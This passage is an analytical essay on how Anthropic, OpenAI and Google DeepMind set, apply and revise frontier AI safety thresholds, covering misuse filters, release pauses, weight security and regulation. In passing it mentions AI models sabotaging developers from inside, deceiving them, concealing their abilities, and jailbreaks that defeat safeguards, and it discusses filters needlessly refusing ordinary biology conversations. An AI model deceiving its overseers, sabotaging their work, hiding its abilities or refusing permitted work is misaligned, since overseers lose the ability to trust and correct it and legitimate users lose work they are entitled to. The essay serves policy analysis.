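| Values that would not surprise METR | As low as 1.3 or as high as 3 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace rising further over the next year.

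The main estimate of 1.9 is below a threshold of 2, so a company that goes by its best guess can say it has not crossed it. A company that has to rule the danger out cannot say this, because the upper bound of the interval is 2.8. The comparison is approximate because METR measured progress against 2024 and 2025, whereas the threshold refers to 2018 to 2024. In August, Anthropic's public report used the best guess.

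Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. If so, publishing it could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to limit. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each reason counted.

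Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, which also covers a speed-up that the company expects but has not yet seen. Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore did not have to wait for a test to prove that a current model was dangerous, which might have come too late. But forecasts depend on judgement, and the company had judged the matter differently in August.

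### The price of the misuse filters

The filters that Anthropic adopted in biology cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. The company considered its first prototype impractical because it was too expensive to run and blocked too many harmless requests. In early 2025 Anthropic published results for an improved version, which increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and could be partly chance.

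By January 2026 a new version needlessly refused about 500 of every million ordinary conversations (0.05%), down from about 3,800, and increased computing by about 1%. Most of the saving in computing came from checking in two stages, as the classifier for Claude Code does. If the first check uses 0.5% as much computing as the model itself, and the second uses 25% but runs on only 2% of conversations, the total is 1%.

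Anthropic was as unsure in 2026 as in 2025 whether its models could help an amateur make a weapon, but its safeguard against that danger had become much less disruptive because it interfered with fewer harmless conversations.

A low average rate of needless refusals can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. If all the needless refusals occur in the 1% of conversations that concern subjects close to the filter's limits, an overall rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% in those conversations. Many of the people affected will be biologists, including some who work on vaccines or disease surveillance, and a filter that stops one in twenty of their conversations is a real obstacle to their work.

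In October 2024, before the filters were in service, Anthropic planned a system of exemptions for such users. It would assess how trustworthy potential partners were and how beneficial their intended use was, and could then relax the safeguards for those who passed. This formal bypass resembles the special operating mode that a factory can add so that a technician can clear a jam without disabling the guard. It lets the company keep a cautious default for everyone else. The risk is that the vetting, which has to make up for the weaker filter, misses dishonest applicants or stolen accounts.

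### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models. The reason given was that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the filters improve. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

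News reports sometimes merged this pause with a separate decision to delay the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the training delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

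In the release pause, the doubtful result concerned the filter, not the model's abilities. A filter that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it works just as well as before. Suppose it lets through 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a new model makes each successful request ten times as harmful. To keep the expected harm the same, the filter must miss only 1 in 1,000. Anthropic could reach that rate immediately by blocking far more conversations, but this would undo much of its progress in reducing needless refusals. Holding the model back gives engineers time to improve the filter instead.

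This is much stricter obedience than the May 2025 precaution, because customers do not get the product. It is also recent, and nobody outside the company can yet say how long it will last or how good the improved filters will have to be.

### Why caution was affordable

Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company can act on a danger that its tests neither confirm nor rule out. Under the bypass condition, however, they had little to gain by not acting. The filters covered a narrow set of subjects, most customers never noticed them, and Anthropic says it could introduce the safeguards alone "at reasonable costs". Ignoring the framework would also have been easy to detect, since Anthropic had published it and reported its test results.

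There is some evidence that the safeguards' low computing requirement was not the whole explanation. Anthropic switched them on in May 2025, when its latest published figure for the extra computing was 23.7%. A version that needed less came eight months later. The company therefore accepted a noticeable increase in computing before it knew how far that increase would fall. The filters used in May may have needed less computing than the published version, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

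Anthropic's decision was probably easier to sustain because OpenAI adopted comparable safeguards within two months, so a customer who disliked biology filters could not simply switch to the other leading company. Anthropic could not have been certain that OpenAI would do this when it made the decision. It credits its framework with encouraging other companies to adopt similar ones. If so, its rivals also bore some of the commercial cost of caution.

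Caution may even help a lab recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that companies they had turned down then took more interest in those practices. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. An executive has an obvious interest in making both claims, but a company that recruits on its reputation for safety would risk that advantage by visibly ignoring its own tests.

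By November 2026 Anthropic could also afford a delay more easily than most. It had just completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do serious damage, though the rise may also have been due to unconfirmed rumours over the weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

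Anthropic was also under pressure. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a statement by a coalition of critics that it was not a safe AI lab. Democrats who had promised AI regulation had just won control of Congress. A company under such pressure might announce a pause to satisfy critics or influence legislation, whatever its tests showed. The announcement included real commitments, such as moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, but we would expect these whether test results or outside pressure led to the pause.

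A pause can set a company back substantially against its competitors and still do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the new model will start from whatever the researchers have learned by then. The same forecasters expected more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. They estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks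 if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

Anthropic could build and pay for all the safeguards it accepted by itself, but it doubts that this will remain true. RAND's strictest proposed security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights. RAND says that meeting this standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it rewrote its framework before its models reached those levels partly because such requirements would be difficult to meet alone.

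## AI labs when the thresholds themselves are changed

The leading AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company that expects to miss a threshold can change it or the safeguards attached to it. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose each change, and the board approves it. A revision may correct a rule that was stricter than the danger required, or it may release the company from a promise that has become burdensome. Outsiders can sometimes tell which from the timing and content of the change, but not from the company's stated reason.

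### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin by requiring tests to flag a model while it was still about a factor of six in "effective compute" away from a dangerous ability. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so a model that narrowly avoided being flagged would still be about a factor of 1.5 short of that ability at the next test.

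In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. In one domain, which the company did not name, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do with six times the effective compute, so they relied on observation and rough forecasts. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on 15 October, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further training would change the results. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

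The buffer resembled an engineer's safety factor, except that an engineer can calculate whether a beam designed for 15 tonnes will hold that load, while Anthropic could not calculate what a larger model would be able to do. Dropping the number therefore removed little protection that the company could have demonstrated, but it did remove a standard that outsiders could use to point out that the margin was missing.

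The same revision lengthened the testing interval. Anthropic had promised to retest a model after every three months of improvements made after its main training, and had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) roughly estimates in a footnote that such improvements are equivalent to a threefold increase in computing per year. On that estimate, a model would improve between tests by the equivalent of 1.7 times the computing instead of 1.3, which is a modest loss if the tests did get better.

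Anthropic justified two other changes by saying that the old rules were, or could be, too cautious. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". Version 2.0 therefore asked staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, using the best tests available at the time. Anthropic also decided that an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently did not call for stricter safeguards, so reaching it would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation. The changelog does not estimate how far the old rules overstated the danger.

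### Employees with access to the weights

The next important change was to Anthropic's standard for protecting the weights of more dangerous models from theft. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, Anthropic promised controls against most risks from insiders, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government.

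Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May and covered only "basic insider risk", which Anthropic defined as the risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard no longer covered anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers in question did not justify protection against these employees. The biological threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The threat from automated AI research came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

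This argument about probabilities is reasonable, but it leaves out that an employee who published stolen weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once. The timing also weakens it, because version 2.1 was only six weeks old and had not claimed that the insider requirement was excessive. As with an engineer's estimate of slack, the claim would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it before the release was close. Some staff had understood the earlier standard to require protection even against skilled employees with authorised access, which would have been very hard to achieve in time. That difficulty explains the date of the change better than a new discovery about the risk does.

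### Separate plans for the company and the industry

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic introduces the industry recommendations by saying that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

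| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams make new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against state hackers |
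| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its own development closely and publish risk reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

Employees with access to the weights, whom Anthropic had excluded from its standard in 2025, therefore reappear in the last row as a danger the industry should guard against.

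Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to produce the agreement about risk that the company had hoped for. American politics had moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness and economic growth. And the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to introduce alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it argued that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

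The argument has some merit, because an easy definition would have let Anthropic keep its promise in name only. But the practical result is similar for anyone who relied on the promise, since Anthropic no longer has to introduce the stricter safeguards before it goes ahead.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in developing a model that could transform AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

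Anthropic also introduced a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it.

### For and against version 3.0

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out arguments for and against the change. Critics fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments and competitors that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits high risk and then defends the release would attract less attention. Many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so they may trust its new promises less. Other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their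 own frameworks. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

Defenders reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. Version 2.0 broadened this to any competitor that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used this exception, it would have been encouraged to argue that it added little to the risk, even if that wasn't true. It also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were expensive. The new policy leaves existing safeguards in place and adds regular risk reports, which also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. Williams and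 Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than promises that the company would not keep.

Some later events favour the defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments should have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This partly answers the complaint that a company which blames weak regulation should campaign for stronger rules. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters and comparing it with the outside hackers it pays to do the same. A nonbinding goal can therefore still produce work, although Anthropic both set this goal and decided that it had met it.

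The November pause on general releases is stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave something up by pausing. It paused nine months after dropping its general promise to do so, which suggests it did not need the promise to make it pause. But it was in a position to pause at the time, and critics worry more about what it would do if it were falling behind.

### Four smaller revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, shows that these changes did not all move the policy in the same direction.

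In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Version 3.0 had applied to models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires a more capable model, able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. But it lowers the required harm to a level comparable to that of COVID-19.

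The threshold for AI research changed too. Version 3.0 compared the pace of AI progress with its average from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 compares it with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 is therefore probably closer to the current wording than to the old one. If research would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace and AI tools doubled it, the overall pace would be unchanged, and under version 3.4 the models would not have crossed the threshold by speeding up research. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend could continue without getting any faster, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of a rapid acceleration.

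These changes probably made the threshold harder to cross, but Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the threshold, so it still had to act. Another revision, in April, increased outside oversight by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July the company restricted the complete reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

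### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's announcement included a new clause that said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

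Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Critics worry that each company could use another's carelessness to justify its own. Suppose the first unguarded model creates a risk of catastrophe of 10 in 1,000 per year, and each additional one adds 1 in 1,000. Five more companies could each truthfully say they had added only a little risk, but together they would have raised it by half, to 15 in 1,000.

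The arithmetic also supports the clause. A single company that kept its safeguards would lower the total by only 1 in 1,000 and might lose customers to less careful competitors. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in the exit clause Anthropic already had, which did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rivals. The clause's effect depends heavily on how OpenAI would judge a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, since every addition in the example looks small by itself.

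OpenAI removed some thresholds altogether. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and stopped specifically testing models' powers of persuasion, in which recent models had already reached "medium" risk. It planned to manage persuasion through its rules for users instead. It also added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. The old framework barred the release of any model rated above "medium" after safeguards, which means OpenAI dropped the persuasion limit when its models were only one level below it.

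OpenAI's next rewrite of its safety framework appears to add requirements. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest level. New monitoring would add about 20% to its computing needs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a certain kind of advanced training. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise this. A company therefore does not always relax its rules when a requirement is burdensome, particularly after a serious incident.

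### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its tests have an alert threshold set below the dangerous level of ability, so that a model should trigger the alert before a later model becomes dangerous. The first version aimed for new tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning. The versions of February and September 2025 kept the idea of a margin but promised regular testing without these figures, which outsiders could have checked. Anthropic also kept the idea of a margin and dropped its checkable numbers.

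An alert leads to preparation but does not automatically require the full safeguards. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the dangerous level but that a successor might reach it within months, and it sped up work on safeguards. Reporting an ambiguous result therefore burdens a company less than it did under Anthropic's old policy, where failing to rule out a danger meant applying the full safeguards, so the company may be more willing to report one. But the alert protects people only if it comes early enough for the company to finish preparing.

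The February 2025 version also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made a comparable distinction a year later.

### When published promises become law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide what level of severe risk is acceptable and include a safety margin when they judge whether a model meets it. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, for improvements after testing and for safeguards that people get round. It must also be appropriate, but the code does not specify its size. Signatories therefore have to justify the kind of allowance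 that Anthropic had found it could not calculate, and may have to rely on argument instead of measurement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company faces more legal risk if it sets a strict threshold and breaks it than if it sets a weak one.

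Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) said its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, describes how its practices meet legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go further. Separating the documents can make each one clearer, but it may also make a company's more ambitious promises harder to enforce if they appear only in the document that was not written to meet legal requirements.

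### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

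OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test of that ability, but its indirect tests had not found it in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, because a model that cannot pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to do serious harm by itself. But the company could have clarified the text before the release, when nobody could have suspected it of choosing an interpretation to fit a finished product. It also relied on indirect tests to show that the extra condition did not apply. Both the meaning of the rule and the model's ability were therefore uncertain, and OpenAI resolved both uncertainties in favour of release.

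### Ambiguity, cost and competition

Cost and competition explain Anthropic's choices in version 3.0 better than loose or ambiguous tests do. If ambiguity had been the main reason for the changes, Anthropic should have relaxed its rules most where the tests were least conclusive. But it kept its biological safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them, even though biology was its own leading example of an ambiguous threshold. It dropped its unconditional commitment to stronger future safeguards, such as protection against state hackers, which would have been far more expensive and might have been impossible to achieve alone. Anthropic largely agrees with this explanation. In the policy, it attributes the new structure to a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace, though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

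Ambiguity still mattered indirectly, because with clear evidence of danger Anthropic might have persuaded governments to impose the same burdens on its competitors, and could then have kept its stricter rules without falling behind. Looseness more plausibly caused the changes of October 2024, when Anthropic explicitly worried about tests that were too cautious. The OpenAI clause, by contrast, takes effect only when a rival acts, however accurate OpenAI's own tests are.

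The claim that enforcement rewards vague wording is logical, but the evidence for it is limited. In the bypass condition, a vague promise lowers d, the chance of getting caught, because outsiders can't easily show that a company has broken it. Version 3.0 appeared less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and it replaced lists of required controls with requests for a "strong argument". Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as one. But it had begun replacing specific rules with general ones in October 2024, almost a year before California passed the law, so SB 53 cannot have started the trend. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with what Anthropic raised from investors. Bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent, and it too falls mostly on companies whose promises are clear enough for outsiders to show they were broken.

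A law can reduce the incentive to be vague if an outsider judges whether a company's framework is good enough, as well as whether the company followed it. The EU's code moves in this direction by requiring signatories to justify their thresholds and margins to a regulator. But outside judges would have the same difficulty as the companies, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability.
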